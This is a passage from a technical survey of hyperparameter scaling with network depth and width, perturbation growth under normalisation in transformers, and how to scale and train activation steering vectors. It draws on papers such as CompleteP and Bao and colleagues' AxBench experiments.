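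This result, like the linearity result of Liu and colleagues, concerns changes to the weights, so it does not determine how closely the model's response scales in proportion to steering strength.

With Adam, CompleteP keeps the µP learning rates for the hidden weights without reducing them further for depth. It also covers weight decay, biases, normalisation weights and Adam's ε. Dey and colleagues found that correcting these smaller settings was essential for stable training at a = 1/2.

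Experiments tested whether the best training settings transfer across depths in transformers with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens. The best learning rate and the best spread of starting weights stayed the same across depths under CompleteP, but shifted under the standard parameterisation, under µP, and at a = 1/2. CompleteP was also the only rule under which deeper models consistently improved without new tuning. In longer runs, with 20 training tokens per parameter, all the rules were less sensitive to the learning rate, but CompleteP still gave the lowest losses.

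The largest comparison used two sets of models with 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, one with the most efficient shape and one that was very deep and narrow.

| Shape and measure | µP (a = 0) | a = 1/2 | CompleteP (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984: loss | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| Compute compared with µP | – | 19.6% more | 11.8% less |
| Average accuracy on six tasks | 54.3% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
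| 179 layers, width 832: loss | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
| Compute compared with µP | – | 23.7% more | 34.4% less |
| Average accuracy on six tasks | 52.0% | 50.1% | 54.3% |

The compute figures come from a curve that Dey and colleagues fitted to three model sizes. They tuned the settings on two-layer models and copied them to deeper ones, so the table reflects both how well each rule trains and how well it transfers. Retuning the 179-layer µP model from scratch might recover part of the 34.4%. Dey and colleagues attribute the gap to µP's settings being further from their best values in deeper models.

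CompleteP also makes unusual model shapes more practical. With it, a model whose width was only about 12 times its depth came within 1% of the best loss for its computing budget. Under µP, the width had to be at least 39 times the depth. Earlier comparisons of model shapes may therefore have underrated deep models, because they used training settings suited to shallower ones.

### The number of matrices in a branch

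Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, trace the disagreement to the number of weight matrices in each branch. They extend the spectral condition from width to depth. Write m for the branch multiplier and ‖·‖ for the largest factor by which a matrix can multiply the typical entry size. With one matrix per branch, the conditions are

m‖W‖ at most of order 1/√L, and m‖ΔW‖ = Θ(1/L)

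For starting weights of the usual size, any multiplier up to 1/√L is allowed. Both a = 1/2 and a = 1 meet this limit, so a developer needs another criterion, such as feature diversity, to choose between them.

With two matrices, Zheng and colleagues require every term that contains an update to be as large as stability permits:

- m‖ΔW₂‖‖W₁‖ = Θ(1/L)
- m‖W₂‖‖ΔW₁‖ = Θ(1/L)
- m‖ΔW₂‖‖ΔW₁‖ = Θ(1/L)

Multiplying the first two conditions and dividing by the third leaves

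m‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ = Θ(1/L)

Since the initial matrices have norms of order 1, the multiplier must be 1/L, as in CompleteP. Adding a third or fourth matrix doesn't change this result, because the conditions already make each update comparable in size to the weights it changes. Replacing more of the matrices in the product with their updates therefore doesn't change the product's order of magnitude.

The algebra is simple and explains why Depth-µP worked in one set of networks and not in another, but it does not prove that a = 1 trains better. The choice of a = 1 follows from requiring the product of the two updates to stay as large as possible, and a transformer with a = 1/2 can be stable and learn features without meeting that requirement. The algebra also does not answer the objection about redundancy. Zheng and colleagues derived the conditions for a linear network and a single training step, and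 needed further assumptions to extend them.

Experiments tested the prediction on GPT-2-style models with widths up to 4,096 and depths up to 256, with each model trained on 300 million tokens for the transfer tests. With two versions of Muon, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant across depth at a = 1 and shifted at a = 1/2. Trends were similar with Shampoo and with Sophia, an optimiser that uses estimates of the loss's curvature. When one more linear layer was added to the end of every attention and feed-forward branch, the best learning rate still transferred at a = 1 and moved upwards with depth at a = 1/2, as the theory predicts for branches with more than two matrices.

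With one version of Muon, the standard parameterisation also seemed to transfer fairly well across the depths tested. Zheng and colleagues suspected that normalisation was hiding its instability. When they removed the normalisation layers, standard training became unstable, while CompleteP remained stable at 256 layers. Even under CompleteP, the best learning rate still shifted slightly with depth. With Sophia, the standard parameterisation reached a lower loss than CompleteP once they had tuned it, so good transfer does not always produce the best final result.

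Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*. They shrink the starting weights in the branches of a residual network by 1/√L instead of using a multiplier, and derive a learning rate proportional to L^(−3/2). Doubling the depth divides this rate by about 2.8. Depth-µP can also be written without a multiplier, but its learning rate for plain gradient descent then falls as 1/L, so doubling the depth only halves it. Wu and colleagues fix the average size of the first change in the activations, while Yang and colleagues consider the whole course of training in the limit of infinite width and depth. Experiments on several architectures matched the −3/2 exponent, but they measured the best learning rate early in training, when the first steps matter most.

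### Depth rules in released models

Zheng and colleagues cite MiniCPM, a family of small, openly released language models, as a practical example of Depth-µP-style scaling. The evidence for CompleteP comes from models trained to test it, and Dey and colleagues leave its use in state-of-the-art models to future work. Neither case shows which depth rule a large released model follows.

The growth formulas can give a numerical prediction about steering only when a is known. For an ordinary transformer with a = 0, they predict that a random perturbation will grow by a factor of about four billion over 64 blocks. Engineers train such models successfully, so the assumption of unit gain must fail. It fails mainly because these models normalise the residual stream before each branch, which stops the branch outputs from growing along with the stream.

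## Normalisation and perturbation growth in transformers, before and after training

In the usual *pre-normalised* transformer, a block computes

h′ = h + F(N(h))

where N is the normalisation step. The stream itself passes through unscaled and can keep getting longer, but the branch F always receives an input of the same length. How strongly a branch responds to a perturbation therefore depends on how long the stream is at that point.

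### The Jacobian of RMS normalisation

Many recent language models use RMS normalisation, which sets the typical entry size to 1:

N(h) = √n h/‖h‖

Most models then multiply each entry by a learned gain, which this formula omits. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points along h. Adding a small perturbation δ changes the length of h by about u·δ, because the part of δ perpendicular to h hardly affects the length. Dividing h + δ by its new length gives

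N(h + δ) ≈ N(h) + (√n/‖h‖)(δ − (u·δ)u)

so the Jacobian is

(√n/‖h‖)(I − uuᵀ)

*DNT* (2025), a paper on where to place normalisation in a transformer, gives the same formula with the gains included. The first factor divides the perturbation δ by the typical entry size of the activation h. The second removes the component of δ along h, since changing h's length doesn't change N(h). The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries. *KiteNorm* (2026) derives that this step removes any part of δ that is the same in every entry.

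Suppose that a steering vector of length 16 is perpendicular to the activation in a model of width 4,096. If the stream has length 64, the vector changes the normalised activation by 25% of its length. If the stream has length 320, the change is only 5%. The stream carries the whole vector in both cases, but every later branch responds to it less in the second. The same applies to the scores for the next token, because models normalise the stream once more before computing them. If the vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the activation, a further 20% of its effect disappears. (These figures hold for small perturbations. At very high strength, N(h + αv) approaches N(v), and making α larger changes little.)

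### Growth as a power of depth

In an untrained network, normalisation also changes how perturbations grow with depth. Let q be the average squared entry of the stream. Each branch receives an input of fixed size, so with random weights it adds about the same amount s to q, and after l blocks

q_l = q_0 + sl

A random branch treats a normalised perturbation much as it treats a normalised activation, multiplying its squared length by s. Normalisation has already divided that squared length by q_l, so

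‖δ_(l+1)‖² = (1 + s/q_l) ‖δ_l‖²

The bracket equals q_(l+1)/q_l. Multiplying these ratios over L blocks cancels everything except the first and last terms, and the squared length grows by

q_L/q_0 = 1 + sL/q_0

With s = q_0 and 64 blocks, the perturbation becomes about 8 times longer. Without normalisation, the growth would be exponential, as *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) also shows for the stream's variance. With normalisation, the stream and the perturbation grow at the same rate, so the perturbation's size relative to the stream stays constant.

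This calculation leaves out attention. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, included it by assuming that each token attends equally to all the others. Attention then lengthens the stream, but it spreads a perturbation at one token so thinly over the others that it contributes almost nothing to the perturbation's growth. The squared length of the perturbation grows in proportion to b^ζ, where b is the number of blocks and

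ζ = m/(m + a)

Here m is the amount each feed-forward network eventually adds to q, and a is the amount each attention layer adds. The default starting weights of the vision transformer in Alekseev's tests give ζ = 2/3. Between block 2 and block 128, the perturbation's length should then grow 4-fold and the stream's length 8-fold, so the perturbation's size relative to the stream should halve. In the middle and deep layers of a vision transformer with 128 blocks, the theory typically predicted the squared Jacobian to within a factor of 1.25 of the measured value.

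The dilution depends on perturbing only one token. Averaging over tokens doesn't shrink a vector added at every token, and the same arithmetic suggests that its relative size should stay roughly constant. Even in this simple setting, the effect of steering only the last token of a prompt could therefore fade more with depth than the effect of steering every token.

### Replacing normalisation with an S-shaped function

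Engineers have recently proposed replacing LayerNorm with functions such as tanh(αh), which act on each entry separately. Here α is a learned scale, unrelated to steering strength. Alekseev found that perturbations grow much faster in these networks.

The function responds only to entries within a fixed distance of zero. As the stream grows, the share of entries in this range falls as 1/√q, and the average squared slope falls with it. LayerNorm's squared response falls as 1/q. Since q grows roughly in proportion to b in both designs, the squared length of a perturbation grows per block by a factor of about

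- with LayerNorm: 1 + c/b
- with the S-shaped function: 1 + c/√b

For c = 0.5 and 64 blocks, the products are about 9 and 890. The first grows as a power law, and the second grows like the exponential of √b, which is faster than any power but slower than an ordinary exponential.

Alekseev trained both kinds of vision transformer on small photographs. The models with LayerNorm learned at about the same rate at every depth tested. Those with the S-shaped function learned more slowly as depth increased and failed to train beyond some depth, although a smaller α increased that depth. The experiment ran each setting once and mostly covered the first 10 to 20 passes through the data, so it is better evidence for the general trend than for the exact depth at which training fails.

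### Two failures of attention at initialisation

Equal attention is itself a problem in a deep network. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) works out when it occurs. An attention layer computes a score for each of the T tokens in the text, exponentiates the scores and divides the results by their sum to get the attention weights. In an untrained model the scores are random. If their spread is small, every weight is about 1/T, so each token receives the same average and the tokens become nearly identical, which is called *rank collapse*. If the spread is large, the few tokens with the highest scores get most of the weight, regardless of what the text means. This is called *entropy collapse*, and it makes training unstable.

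Giorlandino and Goldt used a model of random energies from statistical physics to find a sharp threshold between the two. They write the standard deviation of the scores as β√(ln T), for activations with entries of size 1. If the tokens start out unrelated, the threshold is β = √2, or a standard deviation of about 3.7 for 1,024 tokens. At twice the threshold, attention is as concentrated as it would be if each token split its attention equally between two others.

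Attention alone can fail on either side of the threshold. Starting below it avoids this if the residual connections are strong enough, for the network's depth, to preserve the differences between tokens. As the theory predicted, 60-layer models trained on short stories did not learn when their starting weights came from either failure region. The threshold is exact only for infinitely long texts, and the theory already becomes less accurate at about half the threshold. Alekseev's power law assumes equal attention, so it applies only to networks well below the threshold.

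### How trained layers stretch perturbations

After training, the branches no longer have random weights, so researchers have to measure the growth. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured it in Pythia, a family of open language models released with checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The experiment covered 11 checkpoints of the 6-layer, 70-million-parameter model and 6 checkpoints of the 12-layer, 160-million-parameter model.

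Farid estimated the largest factor σ by which each layer can stretch a small perturbation of a 16-token text. The method, *power iteration*, starts with a random perturbation and repeatedly multiplies it by the layer's Jacobian, then by the Jacobian's transpose, and rescales it. Each round strengthens the most stretched direction relative to the others. Farid used ten rounds and averaged the results over eight prompts.

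The logarithm of σ is a *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*, a version of the random network's exponent for a limited number of layers. For single layers, Farid subtracted the logarithm of the stream's growth, so a value of 0 means that the most stretched perturbation keeps its size relative to the stream. The whole-stack exponent does not include this correction and is the logarithm of the largest stretch from the first layer to the last, divided by the number of layers. *Coherence* is the logarithm of the whole-stack stretch divided by the sum of the logarithms of the single-layer stretches. It would be 1 if the perturbation each layer stretches most left that layer in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

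| Measure | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of a layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Before training, the layer exponent fell with depth in both models, from about 1.2 in the first layer to 0.53 in the last layer of the smaller model and 0.39 in the last layer of the larger one. A residual stream that lengthens with depth would produce this pattern, because later branches would respond less to a given perturbation. Training raised the exponent in every layer. In the larger model, the average relative stretch of a layer rose from a factor of 1.8 to 8.8.

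In the trained 12-layer model, the largest stretch over the whole stack was about 1,050, up from about 220 before training. It would have been tens of trillions if each layer's most stretched direction had lined up with the next layer's. Farid concludes that training makes individual layers more sensitive while their most stretched directions become less aligned.

Both models are tiny by current standards, and ten rounds of power iteration can underestimate σ when several directions stretch by similar amounts. The exponents also describe the perturbation that grows most. An ordinary steering vector should grow less, but the exponents do not measure how much less.

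### Whether the directions of different blocks align

An earlier result looks like the opposite of Farid's. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, examined more than 30 trained language models. For each block, they found the input directions that the residual branch responds to most strongly and the output directions of those responses. These directions were similar across blocks, especially neighbouring ones. Untrained models did not show this *coupling*, and it grew during training in Pythia 6.9B and 12B. Models with more coupling tended to score higher on benchmarks.

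Aubry and colleagues compared the input directions of one block with those of another, and did the same for output directions, so their coupling is high when two blocks do the same thing. Farid's coherence, by contrast, is high when the output direction of one block matches the input direction of the next.

A simple case shows that high coupling and low coherence can occur together. Suppose that each of 12 branches responds only to a direction r and writes its response along a perpendicular direction p, with a gain of 5. The branches are identical, so the coupling is perfect. But a response along p has no component along r, so later branches ignore it. Over 12 blocks, the Jacobian is

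(I + 5prᵀ)¹² = I + 60prᵀ

One block can stretch a perturbation by a factor of 5.2. Compounding that 12 times would give a factor of about 380 million, but the actual maximum is 60. The coherence is 0.21, similar to that of the trained Pythia-160M.

The studies also use different Jacobians. Farid's include the residual connection and cover all 16 tokens at once, while those of Aubry and colleagues exclude it and cover one pair of tokens at a time.

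Measurements on larger models support this reconciliation. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed full Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The leading output directions of one layer overlapped with the leading input directions of the next about as much as random directions would. Inside Llama's branches, input and output directions also overlapped little, as in the example with p and r. However, neighbouring layers were largely unaligned even before training, so the results support Farid's finding of low alignment in trained models but not the claim that training causes it.

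They also multiplied the Jacobians together to follow a perturbation from the first layer to the last. In Llama, whose stream has 4,096 entries, about 7 directions accounted for most of the remaining effect. In OLMo, the number fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards. A random vector has about 4% of its length in any 7 of 4,096 directions, so a vector that lies entirely within them could have an effect roughly 24 times larger. Steering usually starts partway up the model, where fewer layers remain to narrow the set of directions, so the advantage should be smaller.

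Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) give some indirect evidence in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that steering vectors fall in these sensitive directions. They compared how strongly four open models amplify different kinds of perturbation between the middle layer and the output. Perturbations along the directions in which the models' activations vary most had a surprisingly large effect compared with random ones. Steering vectors are built from activations, so they may well have a larger effect than random directions too. The largest of the four models, Qwen3-14B, had fewer strongly amplified directions than the others. Aligning steering vectors with such directions might therefore matter more in larger models, but one model is too few to establish a trend.

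### How the residual stream grows in trained models

The power law is based on the assumption that every branch adds the same amount to the stream. Aubry and colleagues found that the amounts added were roughly equal in untrained models, but that in most trained models the length of the stream grew exponentially with depth.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests a reason. After L unrelated contributions of length 1, the stream has length √L, so a later block needs an output of about that length to overwrite what is already there. Training can lengthen the outputs by raising the learned gains. If each branch output is a fixed fraction f of the stream's length and points in an unrelated direction, each block multiplies the stream's squared length by 1 + f². With f = 0.3, the length grows by 4.4% per block, or 4.7-fold over 36 blocks.

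If trained branches responded to a random perturbation as random branches do, the perturbation would also grow exponentially, and its relative size would again stay constant. But trained branches respond less uniformly across layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the size of the branch's Jacobian fell from 96% to 52% of that of the whole block's Jacobian between early and late layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also reports that late blocks come closer to passing a perturbation on unchanged, and attributes this to the growing variance of the stream.

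The growth also depends on the model's design. *LayerRoPE* (2026) measured it in models that all had 1.3 billion parameters but differed in how they scaled or normalised the branches. By the last layer, one design had 14 times the variance of another. The relative size of a fixed-length vector would therefore be about 3.7 times smaller in the first design.

### Scaling the steering strength

These measurements explain why many researchers set the steering strength according to the length of the stream. To give a vector v a relative size η at a layer where the stream has typical length r, one uses

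α = ηr/‖v‖

Here r can be an average over the layer, as in *How Far Can You Steer?*, or each token's own length, as in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, which tests values of η from 0 to 1. The two rules differ when some tokens have much longer activations than others, because with the layer average, a fixed α gives those tokens a smaller relative push. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* points out that without dividing by ‖v‖, the length of the added vector depends on how far apart the two groups of example prompts are.

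*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steered a model for text and images, argues against using the stream's length as the unit. At the layers it considered, the stream had a length of 244 to 391, while the differences between mean activations had lengths of 33 to 59. With the stream's length as the unit, α = 1 would have made a change about seven times larger than any contrast in the data and produced degenerate text. The study therefore used the length of the difference as its unit. That unit corresponds to an η of about 0.14, so the objection applies to η = 1 and not to measuring relative size. Reporting the change relative to both lengths would show how large it is for the model and how it compares with natural differences.

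Steering vectors of the same size relative to the activations can have different effects at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its steering coefficients by the length of the activations. In a 2-billion-parameter model, that length rose from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficients added vectors 2.5 times as long, and steering at layer 24 produced incoherent text. The paper attributes this to the longer vectors, but their relative size had not changed, so the Jacobian of the normalisation step cannot explain the difference between the layers. Layer 24 is 92% of the way up the model, and perhaps too few blocks remained to correct the disturbance. At a late layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, most of the directions tested needed larger coefficients than any the study had tried.

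## Training a steering vector with rules from the infinite-width limit

Most steering vectors come from averaged activations, but researchers can also train them. They freeze the model's weights and use gradient descent to adjust the vector until the steered model is likely to produce a set of example responses. The learning rates and starting values may have to change with the width n, as they do when training a whole network. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) derived rules for setting both in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* by adapting earlier work on a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute.

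### Exponents for low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a trained n-by-n matrix W and adds a correction BA to it. The matrix A compresses the n incoming activations into r numbers, with r often between 4 and 64, and B expands them into n numbers again. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *LoRA+*, worked out how the learning rates of A and B should depend on width. They write γ[x] for the power of n at which a quantity x grows:

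x = Θ(n^γ[x])

For a vector, x refers to the typical size of its entries. Multiplying quantities adds their exponents, while a sum of quantities has the largest exponent among them. A quantity that doesn't depend on width has exponent 0.

One training step changes the output of the correction, BAh, by

B ΔA h + ΔB A h + ΔB ΔA h

Under Adam, ΔA h is a sum of n aligned terms, as in an ordinary hidden layer, and has size nη_A. The last part of the change therefore has size nη_Aη_B. Training is *efficient* in this framework if the output stays bounded and the updates to A and to B each change it by Θ(1). That requires

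γ[η_A] + γ[η_B] = −1

Hayou and colleagues also wanted the r numbers in the middle to stay bounded, which leaves η_A = Θ(1/n) and η_B = Θ(1).

Without constants, this would make B's learning rate hundreds or thousands of times larger than A's. In the experiments, the best ratio was roughly 4 to 16 for RoBERTa-base (width 768) and 2 to 4 for the much wider Llama-7B. The theory correctly predicted which rate should be larger, but the best ratio depended on constants that vary with the model and task.

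### Two learning rates with a fixed product

Bao and colleagues apply the same method to a vector z = αv that they add to the residual stream at one layer. Earlier methods trained only the direction v, with a fixed or randomly sampled strength α, and then searched for the best α for each finished vector. *Joint training* optimizes v and α together.

Training is *stable* if the entries of z neither blow up nor vanish as n grows, so z = Θ(1). The activations h must be Θ(1) too, and Bao and colleagues assume that pretraining has ensured this, as µP is designed to do. One step changes z by

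Δα v + α Δv + Δα Δv

Efficiency requires all three parts to be Θ(1), so that neither α nor v does all the learning. Adam moves α by about η_α and each entry of v by about η_v, so the third part gives

η_α η_v = Θ(1), or γ[η_α] + γ[η_v] = 0

The exponents add up to 0 for a steering vector and to −1 for LoRA because LoRA's correction depends on h through a sum over n entries, while a steering vector does not depend on h.

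The first two parts limit the starting values, α₀ and v₀. After a few steps, the entries of v are about as large as v₀ or η_v, whichever is larger. If v₀ exceeded η_v by some power of n, Δα v would exceed Θ(1) by the same power. The same argument applies to α₀, so

γ[v₀] ≤ γ[η_v] and γ[α₀] ≤ γ[η_α]

*Beyond Zero Initialization* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) had derived limits of this form for LoRA. The researchers also found that starting both matrices at non-zero values made training less sensitive to learning rates that were too low. The same reasoning applies to steering vectors, because halving both learning rates cuts Δα Δv to a quarter but only halves the contributions that involve α₀ and v₀.

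These conditions still leave one exponent free. As with the equivalent versions of µP, multiplying α and its learning rate by 10 and dividing v and its learning rate by 10 leaves z unchanged and, apart from the effect of Adam's ε, doesn't alter the course of training. The theory therefore constrains only the product of the learning rates and the ratio of each starting value to its learning rate. Bao and colleagues note that analyzing z as a single vector would show only that its starting value and learning rate should be Θ(1), which is little practical help. Splitting z into α and v produces rules with powers of n, but these powers cancel in the product, so the split adds no prediction about z.

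### Starting values for Gemma-2-2B

To fix the free exponent, Bao and colleagues use a common choice for v₀, random entries with variance λ/n, and treat the limits on the starting values as equalities. The rules become

- starting strength: α₀ = β√n
- typical starting entry of v: √(λ/n)
- learning rates: η_α = Θ(√n) and η_v = Θ(1/√n)

The constants β and λ have to be found by trial. Gemma-2-2B has n = 2,304, so √n = 48. With β = λ = 1, the entries of v start at about 1/48, and v has a length of about 1. The strength starts at 48, so the entries of the added vector have size 1 and its length is about 48.

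The learning rates would be c₁/48 for v and 48c₂ for α, with c₁ and c₂ unknown. For a vector added at every token, the search found β = 2, η_v = 0.04 and η_α = 1. These values give a starting strength of 96, with c₁ about 1.9 and c₂ about 0.02. Setting both constants to 1 would have made the learning rate for α 48 times the value found by the search.

### The grid search and the AxBench scores

The tests used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Each vector was meant to make a model include a particular concept, such as online gambling, in its answers to unrelated requests. Bao and colleagues trained each vector on 72 example responses and had GPT-4o mini grade the steered answers from 0 to 2.

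The first experiment trained vectors for ten concepts per model with many combinations of β, λ and η_α, keeping η_v at 0.04. The results were very sensitive to these settings. The highest concept scores came with β above 1 and a higher learning rate for α than for v, which fits the direction of the scaling rules.

They then ran AxBench, a large steering benchmark, with 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of three grades, for including the concept, following the request and writing fluently, so a zero on any grade makes the score zero. They trained some vectors to make the example responses more likely, and others with SimPO, which makes these responses more likely relative to neutral ones.

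| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction, no steering | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Fixed α = 1 in training | 0.072 | 0.024 | – |
| Sampled α in training, then selected | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Joint training | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Joint training, prompt-only | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| SimPO, sampled α, then selected | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
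| SimPO, joint training | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| SimPO, joint training, prompt-only | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Joint training helped with the simpler objective but made little difference with SimPO. Scores varied between concepts with a standard deviation of about 0.37, so an average over 500 concepts has a standard error of about 0.017. The SimPO differences on the Gemma models are smaller than this standard error.

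The older method was also at a disadvantage because it set each vector's strength using answers to only five requests. When Bao and colleagues chose the strengths using all ten test requests, the older method's score on Qwen rose from 0.798 to 0.952, above joint training's 0.919. The 0.952 is too favourable because they picked the best strengths on the test itself, but it suggests that part of joint training's advantage came from avoiding a noisy choice of strength.

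Vectors trained with α = 1 performed very badly even when a new strength was chosen after training, so the problem arose during training. By the scaling argument, each step changes the entries of z by about αη_v, which is 3.8 for α = 96 and η_v = 0.04, but only 0.04 for α = 1. A fixed strength of 1 may therefore have failed because the learning rate was too low for it, rather than because the strength was fixed. The comparison is not enough to confirm this, because the scores for α = 1 come from the original AxBench study, whose other settings may have differed.

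In some of the jointly trained runs, α could hardly change either. For Gemma-2-9B with the simpler objective, α started at about 120 and had 108 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, enough to change it by about 11, or 9%. Consistent with this, Bao and colleagues found that the trained strengths of vectors added at every token varied little between concepts on the two larger models. Much of the benefit there probably came from the good starting strength that the grid search had found.

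That search takes a lot of compute, but it is needed only once for each model and layer. Bao and colleagues estimate that joint training needs up to 768 extra tuning runs but saves 14 strength tests per vector, so the tests saved outnumber the extra runs after about 55 vectors.

### Steering only the prompt

The prompt-only method adds the vector to a few tokens of the prompt but not to the tokens the model generates. The vector affects later tokens mainly because they attend to the altered prompt tokens. Steering the first two and last two tokens gave the best overall scores of the placements tested on all three models. Steering the whole prompt put the concept into more answers but made the answers worse.

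Bao and colleagues also measured the side effects on tinyGSM8K, a shortened test of school-level arithmetic problems. The prompts were about 1,000 tokens long because they included worked examples. The table gives averages over 50 concepts for vectors trained with the simpler objective.

| Measure | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no concept requested | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
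| Accuracy, written instruction | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Accuracy, every token steered | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Accuracy, prompt-only | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Concept score, every token steered | 1.18 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Concept score, prompt-only | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

On the Gemma models, prompt-only steering did less damage partly because it steered less, as the concept often failed to appear with such long prompts. The Qwen result is more convincing because accuracy differed by more than 70 points even though the two methods had the same concept score. The grading somewhat overstated the losses for programming concepts, because it counted an answer as wrong if the model wrote a correct program without stating the result.

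Reducing the strength is a worse remedy. At half strength, steering every token left Qwen with 82% accuracy. But when the model was prompted to avoid the concept, the overall steering score was only 0.15, compared with 0.71 for the prompt-only vector.

The scaling rules are the same for steering only the prompt and steering every token, since they concern the size of z and not which tokens receive it. The trained directions had lengths of about 10 to 40 for prompt-only steering and usually less than 10 for steering every token. The choice of which tokens to steer can therefore change the best settings substantially, even though it is unrelated to width.

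### Why the exponents remain untested

The experiments show that suitable starting values and learning rates exist for three models, but not how those settings depend on width. The table gives the values the search selected for the simpler objective.

| Setting | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width n | 2,304 | 3,584 | 5,120 |
| √n | 48 | 60 | 72 |
| Starting strength, every token | 96 | 120 | 72 |
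| η_α, every token | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| η_α, prompt-only | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |

If the constants were the same in every model, η_α would rise by a factor of 1.5 from the narrowest model to the widest. The selected values do not follow this pattern, but they are weak evidence against it. The search covered only 0.1, 1, 10 and 20, which are much too far apart to detect a factor of 1.5, and it used only three concepts to evaluate each setting. The models also differ in depth, training data and, in Qwen's case, developer, any of which could change the constants.

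Predicted scaling exponents can also be wrong in practice. Haas and colleagues found that, under the standard parameterisation, the best learning rates fell more slowly with width n than the predicted 1/n.

A rule can correctly predict how the largest stable learning rate scales with width without predicting the best rate. In *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) fine-tuned small synthetic networks at widths from 128 to 8,192, using the same learning rate for A and B. When A is initially random and B is zero, the largest stable rate should fall as 1/√n. In the wide networks, the best rate was lower than this limit but higher than a 1/n rule would give. They explain this as a compromise, because at the largest stable rate the r numbers that A passes to B grow with width.

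Scaling rules can also be tested on real models. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) predicted that in one common setup the best learning rate would fall as 1/√r, where r is the LoRA rank, so quadrupling the rank should halve it. They varied the learning rate by factors of two at several ranks and saw roughly this shift in most models. Each sweep kept the model's width fixed, so it tested the exponent for rank but not the one for width.

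For steering vectors, the equivalent experiment would use models with widths from 256 to 4,096 and the same depth, data and µP training rules. Researchers would train vectors for the same concepts at the same layer, scale α₀, v₀ and η_v as the theory prescribes, and sweep η_α by factors of about 1.4. The best η_α should be four times as large in the widest model as in the narrowest. The starting strength α₀ would have to be low enough that α must change during training, because otherwise the result would hardly depend on η_α. A second sweep could scale α₀ with n instead of √n, which should make training increasingly unstable in wider models.

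Even if both predictions held, we would still know little about what the vector does after it enters the residual stream. The later layers affect training only through the gradient, and the derivation assumes that Adam rescales every gradient to size Θ(1). The learning-rate rules are therefore the same whether the vector changes the output greatly or barely at all. Measuring the change in the output scores at each width would show whether a vector with entries of stable size also has a stable effect.

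## Predicting the effect of a small steering vector in GPT-2 with a linear model

The learning-rate rules for steering vectors don't predict how far a vector of a given size moves a model's output. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tried to predict this for small vectors in GPT-2. They built a *surrogate*, a much simpler linear model of how a vector's effect travels from block to block, and compared its predictions with the real network at three sizes. The predictions were best for the largest model, a result they present as a scaling principle.

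### A chain of matrices for the last token

The surrogate follows one vector, the residual stream at the last token of a prompt. Nettasinghe and Joseph hold the activations of all the other tokens fixed and treat each block as a function of this vector alone:

x_(l+1) = f_l(x_l)

The *frozen-context map* treats the activations of the other tokens as fixed. This is exact for a push at the last token, because each token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the push cannot change the others. It is no longer exact when the model writes more text, because new tokens attend to the steered one, or when someone steers every token.

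The map's Jacobian is A_l. The push before block l points along v_l, a difference of means between two classes of prompt (toxic and harmless comments, for example), scaled to length 1. Each layer has its own v_l. The outcome is a score, the component of the final activation along the final direction v_L. For a small push before block k, the gain is therefore

g_k = v_L · A_(L−1) ⋯ A_(k+1) A_k v_k

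In GPT-2-large, each A_l has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns. The surrogate shrinks it to 32 by 32. At every layer, Nettasinghe and Joseph choose 32 perpendicular directions, the first of which is v_l. To find the other 31, they send pushes through Jacobians averaged over 128 prompts and record the directions in which the pushes arrive. If the columns of P_l are the chosen directions, the reduced matrix is

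Ā_l = P_(l+1)ᵀ A_l P_l

Since the first direction is always the concept direction, the predicted gain is the top-left entry of the product Ā_(L−1) ⋯ Ā_k. Each multiplication discards any part of the perturbation outside the 32 directions, even if a later block would have made that part affect the score.

### Gain curves in GPT-2-large

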